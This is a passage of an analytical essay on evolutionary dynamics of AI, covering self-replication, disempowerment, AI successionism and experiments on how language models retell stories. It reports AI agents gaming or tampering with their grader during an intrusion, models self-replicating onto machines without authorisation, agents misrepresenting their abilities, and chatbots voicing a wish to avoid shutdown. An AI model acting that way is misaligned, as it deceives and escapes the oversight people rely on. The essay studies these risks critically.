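The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that takes an AI agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, tests it, and keeps it if it is useful. Since the agents are programmers, they can get better at producing their own successors. Müller and colleagues consider this a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people still decide which agents reproduce, because agents stay in the archive by passing coding tests that people chose. He is right about the system as its designers built it. But no engineer needs to write the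 next agent, so people control the process almost entirely through their choice of tests.

Müller and colleagues also point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, which they think looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs without a central plan. Because AI breeders will also want different things, he expects their systems to develop in different directions instead of all becoming selfish. If some breed AI systems to be addictive or to attack computers, he blames the breeders' intentions, as he would blame a tobacco company for its cigarettes. This is a fair point about the cause, but it matters less to the victims, and it leaves open whether a system bred to evade security software would stay under its breeder's control.

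Boudry's main example about intelligence is chess computers. Programmers have selected them for strength for decades, and the machines now beat every grandmaster without having become harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess. The worry about AI agents is that the skills they need for ordinary work, such as writing code and operating computers, are also the skills they would need to copy themselves.

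In *Reply to Boudry*, published on 2 July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that even careful breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and tests will miss rare failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, testers need about 30,000 trials. A popular system could perform that many tasks in minutes, and the failure might be serious. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepted this risk but repeated that animal breeders had long worked in the same way.

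They disagree more deeply about deception. The reply warned that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI systems leverage over people, which they could use to gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce. Boudry thinks today's models only appear to deceive. In his view, they learned from human writing, so they produce lies where a human character would lie, just as they produce declarations of love in a romance. A moth with false eyes on its wings benefits from the deception because moths with better eyespots leave more offspring. Boudry argues that a deployed language model doesn't benefit in this way, since its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

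That may be true after deployment, but it's doubtful before, because a model that behaves well only in tests is more likely to be released than one that shows its faults. Boudry replies that deception is a disadvantage because companies retrain models when they discover it, but this doesn't apply to deception they miss.

The two sides also disagreed about how much to do while the evidence is still uncertain. Müller and colleagues invoked the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objected that precaution can also cause harm, citing nuclear power, where excessive caution led to thousands of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He accepted that irreversible catastrophes may be an exception, so the disagreement still depends on how likely such a catastrophe is.

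Boudry also disputed a comparison with the coronavirus by Müller and colleagues, who had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". He pointed out that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had been evolving in wild animals for many millions of years, whereas people have bred AI systems from the start. The reply said he had misread the comparison, which was about acting on known dangers before a disaster.

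Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, but they disagree about how close such agents are, whether intelligence tends to undermine control, and whether an escape would be a catastrophe or a lasting nuisance. Heylighen sides with Boudry on current systems, but his argument holds only while people select those systems for usefulness.

### Harm without selfishness

Hendrycks and Boudry disagree about whether AI will become selfish, but both treat selfishness as the main danger from evolution. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject this view in their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* article, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous".

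The simulated market run by Pilgrim and colleagues shows how evolution can do harm without selfishness. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell only because it was tied to token use, even though an agent that charges its customers for useless answers looks selfish. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across 1,751 agents, so a market that favoured short answers also favoured wrong ones.

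Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version of the market ten times, and the agents' ancestry shows how strong the selection was. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all 20 agents in the final round descended from the same founder. Across those ten runs, the largest family averaged 93% of the final population, compared with 47% in the market that punished errors and 32% when the experimenters removed agents at random.

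This was a breeder scenario as Müller and colleagues define it. The experimenters wrote the payment rule and controlled all reproduction, and the useless agents took over anyway. Controlling reproduction is therefore not enough if the breeder rewards the wrong thing.

Outright deception can emerge in similar conditions. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions between rounds. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Each agent was adapting on its own, so the experiment is evidence about competitive pressure more than about natural selection.

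### When AI systems no longer need people

If AI systems escaped, Boudry would expect an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones. He notes that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. As an exception to the general pattern, he mentions that early humans drove several species of large animal to extinction, which he attributes to the gap in intelligence between hunters and prey.

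Parasites also depend on their victims more than hunters do. A parasite dies without a host, but people who have killed the last mammoth can eat something else. This difference is central to Lo and Zhao's model of human–AI coevolution, in which people repair helpful AI systems first after a shared failure.

A simplified version of the model shows how much depends on it. Let r be the chance of a shared failure in each generation, c the share of growth that a system gives up by helping people, and s the share of systems that can recover from a failure on their own. A lineage that helps people a fraction f of the time then has a long-run growth rate of

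(1 − r) ln(1 − cf) + r ln(s + (1 − s)f)

The first term covers normal generations, in which helping has a cost. The second covers failures, after which people repair the helpful systems and some of the others repair themselves. The growth rate is highest at

f = r/c − (1 − r)s/(1 − s)

or at zero if that formula gives a negative number. With r = 0.05 and c = 0.10, and no system able to repair itself, f is 0.5, as in Lo and Zhao's earlier example. If 20% of systems can repair themselves, f falls to 0.26. Above about 34%, it reaches zero and selection favours systems that never help. (The full model also allows for people who repair the wrong systems.)

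Lo and Zhao expect this kind of dependence to weaken. AI lineages that invest in repairing themselves can come to need people less. Even if they don't, a growing AI population leaves less of the limited human help for each system. People may also stop rewarding helpful systems. In the model, people keep checking which systems deserve help only if enough of them already do so to keep AI systems helpful. Below that level, fewer people check, AI systems become less helpful, and people have even less reason to check.

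AI systems may help people, but not enough to keep them alive. If humanity needed AI systems to help at least 40% of the time, the human population in the simplified model would begin to decline once about 10% of systems could repair themselves, even though selection would still favour a fair amount of help. A shrinking human population can repair fewer systems, which makes helping people even less worthwhile for AI. When AI can grow without people, this feedback loop can end in human extinction.

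In the model, the human population never falls to zero if AI systems can't repair themselves. When the population declines, the systems go without repairs, so they become rarer and do less damage. This supports Boudry's comparison with parasites, but only for AI that still depends on people. The result also doesn't show how many people would be left or how well they would live.

Lo and Zhao assume that unhelpful AI would harm humanity, so their model isn't evidence that it would. In their equations, self-directed AI reduces human population growth, and its influence increases as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. Their contribution is a list of the conditions under which natural selection would restrain AI. They also find that if people force AI systems to be helpful and later lift the restrictions, the helpfulness gradually disappears unless helpful systems still gain something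 from it.

### Replacement or merger

Müller and colleagues interpret evolvable AI as a possible major evolutionary transition. The term usually refers to a change in which once independent units become parts of a new, larger unit of selection. For example, the cells of plants and animals arose when one microbe began living inside another and the two came to reproduce as one. Müller and colleagues instead suggest that evolution could move to new units made of new materials, which they call "Life 2.0". Szathmáry warns that AI might replace humans or at least dominate them.

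Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, describe an alternative closer to the history of the cell. As people and AI come to depend on each other, they could become a single individual that selection acts on as a whole. People whose AI partners helped them thrive would leave more descendants, and so would those partners.

For this to work, children must inherit the partnership. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that this would be simple to arrange, since parents could copy the algorithms from their own AI devices onto their children's. This cultural practice can supply the inheritance that selection requires without any change in biology. A family's AI system would then pass from parent to child and spread only if the family did, so selection would favor systems that keep the family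 healthy.

The current AI market works almost the opposite way. Millions of people use the same few models and switch when a better one appears. If every family has the same AI system, selection between families can't favor one system over another. And if a system can spread horizontally between strangers, its spread doesn't depend on its current user having children, or even doing well.

AI systems also change much faster than human generations turn over. Suppose developers update systems once a year, and a trait gives systems that have it a 10% advantage in being copied at each update. Over a human generation of 30 years, the ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it grows about 17-fold. If the trait harms users, selection between families will have had only one round to act against it. A merger would therefore need unusually strict rules about who can copy which system, and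 perhaps about how quickly systems can change.

A merger wouldn't necessarily be good for people either. The microbes that became part of larger cells survived as mitochondria, which supply energy and can't live on their own. Humans could end up in a similar position in a joint individual. The species would continue, but people might lose control of their future. Losing that control would count as an existential catastrophe even if the population kept growing.

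### How near the conditions are

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) recommends judging this by looking for five properties in a deployed AI system: it can start new copies, its changes persist, it has a way to produce variation, something selects among the variants, and it has access to the outside world through tools such as browsers or rented computers.

Researchers have shown that AI systems can copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit instruction to do so. They also cite *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (2026), in which models exploited security weaknesses to copy themselves onto other machines without authorisation. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities didn't evolve, but argue that they make uncontrolled evolution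 possible.

A population of copies grows only if each one leaves, on average, more than one successor that survives long enough to copy itself. For example, if each copy makes 1.5 more before it stops working, and defenders delete 40% of the new copies before they can copy themselves, the average is 0.9 and the population dies out. If defenders delete only 20%, the average is 1.2 and the population doubles about every four rounds of copying. Showing that a model can copy itself therefore doesn't show whether its population would grow, which also depends on the cost of computing and the quality of the defences.

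Existing AI systems also show persistence and variation. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a system whose AI agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. Lo and Zhao cite AIDE², an AI research agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and tests the results. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, both systems do part of the work of AI development. Such searches are also growing in scale. OpenAI reports that in September 2026 about 10,000 agents worked at once on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow and produced a proposed solution in about 88 hours.

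The intrusion into Hugging Face in July showed that AI agents can gain more access to the outside world than their developers intend. According to Lo and Zhao, much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The episode is a warning about containment and about tests that AI systems can manipulate, but it isn't an example of evolution, which would require the agents to leave modified descendants that competed over many generations.

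Selection outside human control is the property with the least evidence. People choose the tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine and wrote the payment rule in the simulated market. For selection to happen without that control, someone would have to let AI agents pay for their own computing, revise themselves and start successors, all in one system and for long enough that the successful lineages displaced the rest. Each of these abilities exists in some form, so Boudry's view that a feral population is still far off depends on nobody combining them, or on defenders finding the resulting population while it is still small.

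## Could AI spread ideas that work against human survival?

AI could change which ideas people hold even if no AI system ever reproduces. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could also remove an old limit on how much harm an idea can do. Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. The paper describes how this might happen in the economy, government and culture, and its account of culture draws directly on cultural evolution.

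### Why harmful ideas have needed living people

Books and recordings can store ideas, but until recently ideas spread only when people learned them and passed them on. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people kept culture roughly compatible with human welfare. Useful ideas, such as recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes, spread partly because the communities that had them did well. Harmful ideas spread too, but a community that adopted a ruinous one tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the idea disappeared with the community.

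They describe this as an imperfect guardrail. It restrains the worst ideas without ensuring that the rest are good, and it works slowly. For example, toxic elixirs of immortality survived in China for centuries, since people who were poisoned slowly could keep recommending them for years.

People also correct their culture on purpose, through schools, criticism and rules about what others may publish. Kulveit and colleagues count this as a second source of protection, but it also depends on people making the corrections.

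### How AI changes selection and speed

AI systems now write, recommend and discuss ideas as well as storing them. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to favour ideas that AI systems can easily understand and pass on, or that benefit AI systems.

A small example comes from May 2024, when Google's AI advised people to add glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The advice came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited her article when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, 2026) attributes this to the article entering the systems' training data. An AI search tool could also have found the article online, so the episode is better evidence of a loop between people and AI than of what models learn in training. Without AI in that loop, human cooks would not have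 settled on the recipe.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the reports became material for training later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model, Meta's Llama 3.1. The harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent it.

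AI could also speed up cultural change, which would be a problem even if people remained the only audience. Advertisers already test several versions of a message and keep the one that gets the most clicks. AI could do this for conspiracy theories or political slogans on a much larger scale, while people would still need time to learn what to distrust. Suppose the public needs two years to recognise a new kind of scam. If a new kind appears every five years, people can recognise all of them for three years out of five. If one appears every three months, there are always about eight that people can't yet recognise.

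People have reasons to accept this without being forced. An AI companion can offer patience and affection that many people can't get from others, and AI-made entertainment is cheap and fits individual tastes. As more conversation passes through AI systems, people who avoid those systems miss more of it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a worse outcome. In the milder one, human culture flourishes but loses its influence. They compare this with Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom have more ways than ever to make and share their art but remain marginal in the states where they live. In the worse outcome, AI systems shape most of what people know about the world, and people can hardly follow the contests between ideas in which they have become a resource.

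### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, uses a disaster in what is now South Africa to illustrate the old limit on the spread of harmful ideas. In 1856, a Xhosa girl named Nongqawuse prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, the dead would rise, healthy cattle would appear and the British colonisers would be driven out. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Kulveit points out that nobody believes the prophecy today; it stopped spreading because it ruined the community that believed it.

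He compares this to disease. A germ that kills its victims quickly has little time to infect anyone else, which limits how deadly a successful germ can be. But the limit applies only to the germ's main host. If a virus lives mostly in one species and occasionally infects another, it can be arbitrarily deadly to the second species and still persist in the first. Similarly, if ideas spread mainly between AI systems, an idea could survive however much it harmed people.

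Kulveit is more worried about ideas that persuade people to spend their money and effort helping AI spread those ideas further than about mass self-destruction, which he doesn't think is the most likely result. Votes and property would offer little protection, because people would use them to support what they had come to believe, just as the Xhosa, he says, would have voted to kill the cattle.

Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, gives the same estimates of cattle and deaths, and adds that at least another 40,000 people left their homes to look for food. He says about 85% of adult men took part. That figure may be too high for the Xhosa as a whole, because Peires (1986), in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, derives it from population returns for the seven most affected chiefdoms in one British-ruled territory.

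The record fits less well with Kulveit's account of how the belief ended. August 1856 was the first date Nongqawuse gave for the dead to rise. When they didn't, believers blamed those who had refused to kill their cattle, because the prophecy required every animal to die. This kept the movement going through three more disappointments, until a last one in May 1857 ended it. By then, about 80% of the Xhosa were dead or homeless. Starvation and a failed prediction came together, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. If the failed prediction mattered most, the episode is better evidence of how beliefs end when events disprove them than of how they end when they ruin their hosts, and a belief that sets no date can't be disproved that way.

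Some of the beliefs also survived. Prophets had called for the slaughter of certain cattle since the 1810s, and the hope of a coming redeemer, which combined Christian and Xhosa ideas, remained strong well into the twentieth century. The order to destroy all the cattle and grain at once disappeared. This partly corrects Kulveit, but it is also roughly what we would expect from his argument, because the most destructive part disappeared and the less harmful parts remained.

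Christian missionaries had brought the doctrine of bodily resurrection to the Xhosa, in something like a jump between hosts. Churches elsewhere would have kept the doctrine alive whatever happened to the Xhosa. One suggested route for this influence is Nongqawuse's uncle, whom Peires identified as a former servant of an Anglican archdeacon. *Raising the dead* (Davies, 2007) challenges that identification, but missionaries had been preaching in the region for decades, so the influence doesn't depend on him.

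One reader objected that the Xhosa are an odd model for human extinction because there are now more than nine million of them. Kulveit's comparison requires only that the belief died out. But the Xhosa's survival shows that a people can adopt a catastrophic idea and recover. Recovery would be harder if every community adopted the idea at once.

### When does a harmful idea spread?

A toy example shows what AI could change. Let R be the number of new adopters that each carrier of an idea produces:

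R = bT + a

Here b is the number of people a carrier converts each year, T is the number of years the carrier stays active, and a is the number of people AI systems convert for each carrier, perhaps by repeating what the carrier has posted online.

Suppose b = 0.4, and the idea does so much damage that carriers stay active for only two years. Without AI, R is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Each round of carriers is smaller than the last, so 1,000 carriers become about 107 after ten rounds and the idea dies out. If AI adds a = 0.5, R rises to 1.3, and 1,000 carriers become about 13,800 after ten rounds, as long as there are enough people left to convert. (All these numbers are invented.)

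The idea spreads if T is greater than (1 − a)/b. Without AI (a = 0), carriers must stay active for more than 30 months. With a = 0.5, the threshold falls to 15 months. Kulveit fears the case where a exceeds 1, in which the idea spreads no matter how quickly it ruins the people who hold it.

However, AI can remove the limit on harmful ideas without favouring them. Suppose followers of an ideology's mild version stay active for five years, and followers of its harsh version for one year. With b = 0.4 and no AI, R is 2.0 for the mild version and 0.4 for the harsh one. If AI adds two converts per carrier to each version, R rises to 4.0 and 2.4. The harsh version now spreads, but more slowly than the mild one. It overtakes the mild version only if AI systems promote it more, for example by adding four converts per carrier, which raises its R to 4.4.

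A reader of *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* objected that most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa carriers, so by Kulveit's logic they should have evolved to be as bad for the Xhosa as possible. Another reader replied that we should expect indifference, since an idea doesn't spread better merely because it kills people it doesn't need. Both points show that Kulveit's argument also needs a reason why AI systems would promote a harmful version of an idea more than a harmless one. The harmful version might hold people's attention better, or it might persuade them to give up money or computing power that helps the idea spread.

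It also matters whether AI's contribution grows with the number of believers. Suppose people alone give R = 0.8, and a chatbot converts 100 more people in each round regardless of how many believers there are. The idea then persists, but the number of believers settles at 500, where the 100 new converts replace the 20% lost each round. Finding that a chatbot keeps repeating a dangerous claim therefore doesn't show that the claim will spread through society.

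Social media is a partial test. Platforms spread ideas whether or not the people who believe them are thriving, and so far this has not threatened human survival. One commenter on Kulveit's essay thought the same would probably be true of AI, and guessed that the chance of an existentially bad outcome is about 10% if people have AI advisers that faithfully serve them. But the comparison is imperfect, because social media has mostly spread what people wrote, whereas AI systems can write the material and argue for it with each reader separately.

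### The idea that AI should succeed humanity

Kulveit's main example of an idea that might spread in this way is AI successionism, the view that AI should replace humanity or that it would be acceptable if it did. Some prominent technologists have said things like this. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Google co-founder Larry Page calling superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, saying that AI could displace us and that "we should not resist succession". According to openparliament.ca, David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity.

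In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) explains why successionism might spread, but does not assess whether it is true. His explanation starts with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. An engineer may have heard the arguments that advanced AI could kill everyone, yet work on making AI more advanced and think of herself as a good person. She could resolve the conflict by changing jobs, or by adopting a belief that makes her job seem admirable, such as the belief that AI systems are humanity's children and deserve to inherit the world.

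Kulveit lists other sources of discomfort. People may grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, and thinking about extinction is frightening. They don't want to be on the losing side of history. They have also learned from the past few centuries that technology usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it might end human life. Successionism eases all of this discomfort by presenting the loss of human control as good, inevitable or both.

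People can combine ideas that are already popular into an ideology that works against human survival. Campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals provide the argument that preferring humans is a form of prejudice. Some environmental writing provides the idea that humanity has behaved too badly to deserve its position. Theories of history provide the claim that no one can stop what is coming. Most combinations won't catch on, but people repeat the ones that relieve their discomfort.

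AI systems may then start to spread these ideas themselves. Kulveit argues that without moderation, the chatbot characters that last are those that persuade people to protect them, often by claiming to be conscious. Companies, however, train their assistants to seem harmless and sometimes to deny being conscious. He expects these opposing pressures to produce mild versions of successionism, such as talk of a "partnership" between humans and AI, more often than open calls for AI to replace humans.

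This story is plausible, but Kulveit supports it only with quotations, not a survey of how many people hold the view or why. He also says successionism is one of the less common ways to resolve the conflict. Many developers tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. Any of these beliefs would relieve the engineer's discomfort, so dissonance alone can't explain why someone chooses successionism.

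Researchers could test this explanation. Kulveit expects the discomfort to be strongest among people close to AI development and to grow as more powerful AI approaches. If he is right, successionism should be more common inside AI companies than outside, and should become more common there over time. Comparing insiders with outsiders wouldn't be enough to confirm the explanation, because people who already welcome AI successors may be more likely to join these companies. Following the same employees for several years would be more informative.

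Some people may also reach the view by reasoning from moral principles. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) blames utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. He warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to bring it about. A belief reached this way would be just as dangerous as one that spread by relieving discomfort, but it calls for a different response, since someone persuaded by an argument may change their mind on hearing a better one.

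### Memetic capture

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, June 2026), a workshop paper, defines the wider danger of memetic capture as a process in which AI agents gradually displace the ways that human communities produce, select, pass on and argue about their culture. The definition also requires that cultural evolution no longer mainly serves human flourishing or responds to what people prefer, and that people cannot recognise what has happened.

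Sahoo describes three ways this displacement could occur. AI-made stories, music and analysis could take the audience that human creators need to earn a living. Recommendation systems could determine which works and opinions anyone sees. AI companions, tutors and therapists could replace the friends and colleagues with whom people work out what they value, which Sahoo considers the most profound change.

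The last condition in the definition matters because people may not notice a shift in their values the way they would notice losing a job. They may simply feel that they want different things. Kulveit similarly says that disempowerment will probably feel fine, because the culture around it will include explanations of why it is good.

The same condition makes memetic capture very hard to diagnose. People who complain about AI's influence on culture have recognised it, so they aren't captured, but contentment could be a symptom of capture or could mean that nothing is wrong. An observer therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on how people feel, such as the share of widely read work that humans wrote. Even this measures displacement rather than harm, since readers might have good reasons to prefer AI-written thrillers.

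Sydney doesn't meet Sahoo's definition of memetic capture, though Sahoo calls it a case "at micro-scale". Users and journalists noticed the strange behaviour immediately, and companies changed their models to stop it. People also did much of the spreading, by coaxing the character out of the chatbot and publishing what it wrote. Sydney is a good example of an idea that AI systems reproduce easily, but that is only one part of Sahoo's definition.

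### Do people copy ideas or rebuild them?

A more basic objection comes from cultural attraction theory, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber set out in *Explaining Culture* (1996). Sperber argued that people rarely copy ideas, and instead pick up fragments and rebuild the rest from what they already know and find natural. Someone who hears a long folk tale will forget most of the wording and tell a version that makes sense to them. Retellings therefore drift towards certain forms, called attractors, and a tale can stay stable for centuries even though nobody repeats it accurately. If culture works this way, comparing ideas to viruses is misleading, because people don't rebuild a virus from what they already know when they catch it.

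The theory gives some grounds for optimism. As long as people do some of the retelling, they should pull strange ideas back towards human common sense. For example, a cook who read the glue recipe would probably leave out the glue.

But AI systems rebuild ideas too, and different ideas may come naturally to them than to people. Sydney fits Sperber's theory better than a theory of copying, because Llama 3.1 needed only a few lines, rather than a transcript of the original, to produce the rest of the character.

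A story could be placed on a scale where 0 is the version people find most natural and 1 is the version AI systems tend to produce. If each retelling moved the story halfway towards the teller's end of the scale, and people and AI systems took turns, the story would settle into a pattern where people tell it at 0.33 and AI systems at 0.67. With nine AI retellings for every human one, people would tell it at about 0.50. Each human retelling would still halve the story's distance from 0, but people would end up further from the version they would have reached by themselves.

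Sperber's objection therefore changes Kulveit's argument but does not refute it. Boyd and Richerson's models of blending showed that selection can still act on ideas that people alter as they pass them on. In Sperber's account, the outcome depends on how AI systems change ideas as well as how often they repeat them.

### How easily could AI persuade people?

The psychologist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most accounts of propaganda suggest. They compare a new claim with what they already believe, and they consider whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to mislead them. He says that mass persuasion usually fails, and that when it appears to work, people were mostly already inclined to agree. Many people who profess strange beliefs do very little to act on them.

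The cattle-killing provides evidence on both sides. Several facts about it support Mercier. Peires found that cattle disease prepared the way for the prophecy. Lungsickness, an incurable infection, had already killed about 100,000 cattle, and owners had begun to slaughter healthy animals before they could catch it. The disease never reached the herds of Chief Anta, whose chiefdom was the only one that refused entirely to take part. Some people who visited Nongqawuse expecting to believe her came away convinced that she was a fraud. Most Xhosa had only conflicting rumours to go on, and Peires thinks they probably relied on attitudes they already had.

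On the other hand, most men in the affected areas destroyed their families' main source of food, so the belief certainly changed what they did. Some did so unwillingly because relatives threatened them with spears. A harmful idea can therefore have terrible effects without convincing everyone, if it suits the circumstances of enough people and they pressure the rest.

Some of Kulveit's readers thought that his argument required AI with superhuman powers of persuasion, and that aligned AI advisers could warn people about manipulation before such powers appeared. Kulveit replied that ordinary ability is enough, and gave the example of the philosopher Will MacAskill, who isn't irresistibly persuasive but helped develop a set of ideas that led many people to give away money or change careers. The example shows that ideas can redirect a lot of resources through normal discussion, but not that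 they can easily do so against people's interests, since MacAskill's readers could examine his arguments and many of them already wanted to do good.

Advisers would help only if people trusted them for good reasons. An adviser that had absorbed a harmful idea would pass it on, and a person who already held it might prefer an adviser that agreed. People who can compare several independent advisers are more likely to notice when one is unreliable.

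### Does explaining a belief refute it?

Even a correct account of why successionism spreads wouldn't show that it is false. People believe in germs partly because their teachers told them to, and that belief is true. Kulveit says he is setting aside the question of whether successionism is true, but he also calls it false and dangerous. Readers may think his explanation has disproved it.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that someone could write almost the same essay about concern for AI safety. Believing that the world is in danger, and that you are among the few who understand why, can also be flattering. Ngo thought it was bad practice to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit agreed that he should have used several examples, and said he had somewhat similar worries about how belief in AI doom spreads. He defended his choice of successionism by arguing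 that it has no obvious practical use and that almost no philosophers endorse the forms he discusses, so its spread needs some other explanation. He gave no count of philosophers, and his defence assumes that the arguments for successionism are poor, which its supporters deny.

An explanation of this kind can still affect how much weight to give a belief's popularity. Suppose 30% of AI developers would become successionists if the view were correct and only 10% if it were mistaken. Finding that 30% hold it would triple the odds that it is correct. If discomfort would lead 30% of them to the view whether or not it was correct, the same finding would leave the odds unchanged. The explanation would not affect the strength of the arguments for the view.

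Kulveit argues against succession in an appendix. He says most people want their children to inherit the future, and nobody has the right to decide otherwise for them. We also don't understand consciousness or value well enough to know what replacing humanity would destroy, and the decision might be irreversible. Humanity could become much wiser before choosing whether to hand anything over. These arguments would apply even if discomfort had played no part in forming successionist beliefs.

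## What do experiments show about transmission between AI systems and people?

Kulveit's argument about harmful ideas rests mostly on anecdotes, such as the glue recipe and the Sydney character. Researchers have also begun to measure what AI systems keep, change and drop when they pass information on. Much of this work builds on *Machine culture* by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023). They define machine culture as culture that machines generate or mediate, and argue that machines now affect all three parts of cultural evolution: variation, transmission and selection.

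Machines add variation by producing things that people can copy. Image generators combine familiar ideas, as in an armchair shaped like an avocado. Other systems depend less on human culture. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days, without studying any human games.

Chatbots transmit culture both by storing knowledge, as a book does, and by answering questions, as a teacher does. A chatbot could help keep a dying language alive, but it could also damage the language if speakers used it to correct their writing and its training data contained few good examples.

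Recommender systems take over some of the selection by choosing what to show people online. If two customers have bought the same films and music, a shop's software may show one of them a book that the other liked. People also select machines, by choosing products and by rating a model's answers during training. Brinkmann and colleagues note that such ratings can have unintended effects, such as making chatbots express a stronger desire to avoid being shut down.

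The framework doesn't predict whether AI will make culture more uniform. A few dominant models could make people more alike, or personalised models could leave them with little in common. Brinkmann and colleagues call their list of possible effects tentative, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

### The telephone game

The main experimental method is the transmission chain, a laboratory version of the game of telephone. The first participant reads a story and retells it, the second retells the first one's version, and so on. Researchers track which details survive. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, for example, 1,080 people formed 360 chains of three. Some chains began with a neutral story and others with the same story plus one disgusting, threatening or negative detail.

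Transmission chains are useful because they magnify small biases. Suppose each person keeps a threatening detail 90% of the time and a neutral one 80% of the time. The difference is hard to notice after one retelling, but after ten, 35% of the threatening details survive, compared with 11% of the neutral ones.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, used ChatGPT in place of human participants. They took stories from five earlier studies and asked the January 2023 version of the chatbot to summarise each one, then summarise its own summary, and then summarise that second summary. They ran five such chains for each study.

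ChatGPT's biases resembled those of people. Its summaries kept more gossip about a student's affair with a professor than facts about the weather. When a man in a story took an old woman's bag, possibly to help her, the summaries mostly made him a thief. The biases varied widely in size. The model kept warnings that a running shoe could sprain an ankle about 52 percentage points more often than other statements about the shoe, but it kept details that fitted gender stereotypes only about 6 points more often than details that didn't.

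Acerbi and Stubbersfield think ChatGPT learned these preferences from human writing, which contains the sort of material people like to repeat. If so, AI summaries could reinforce the same preferences in people. A preference for information about threats could help warnings about dangerous technology spread, but it would help false warnings just as much.

The experiment shows little about long chains because most of the change happened in the first summary, and the instruction to shorten the story left little room for invention. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* counted new material as well as lost material, and found that the emotions in a story stayed fairly stable. A model may therefore keep the bad news but add something cheerful to balance it.

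Perez and colleagues used longer chains and larger groups. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), they passed a story through 50 AI agents and found that it changed in bursts separated by periods of stability, as human culture often does. The word "magic" survived almost to the end, while "learn" disappeared within a few retellings. Stories became more alike in groups where each agent could read more of the others' stories. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) compared six models on three kinds of task over 50 generations. Texts shifted more strongly towards the forms a model tends to produce when the instructions were open-ended than when they were narrow.

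These preferred forms are the attractors that Sperber described in human culture. The experiments support the claim that AI systems rebuild ideas in their own way, and that the result depends on the model and the task people give it.

### What newer models lose

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran the longest of these chains in *Lost Before Translation*. They had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash pass messages to fresh copies of itself 100 times, instructing each copy to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They repeated every chain 100 times.

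One chain began with an invented news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. Of the 26 facts and phrases the researchers tracked, about nine survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt usually disappeared within one to three steps. A councilman's warning that costs were likely to rise could therefore disappear, or lose the word "likely" and become a statement of fact.

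Repeated retelling moved texts towards a middle level of confidence. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and scored their assertiveness from 0 to 10. The versions were 4.81 points apart at the start. After 100 retellings, they were 0.60 points apart and clustered around 4.4. If the change had been steady, each retelling would have removed only about 2% of the remaining difference, which a reader comparing consecutive messages would be unlikely to notice.

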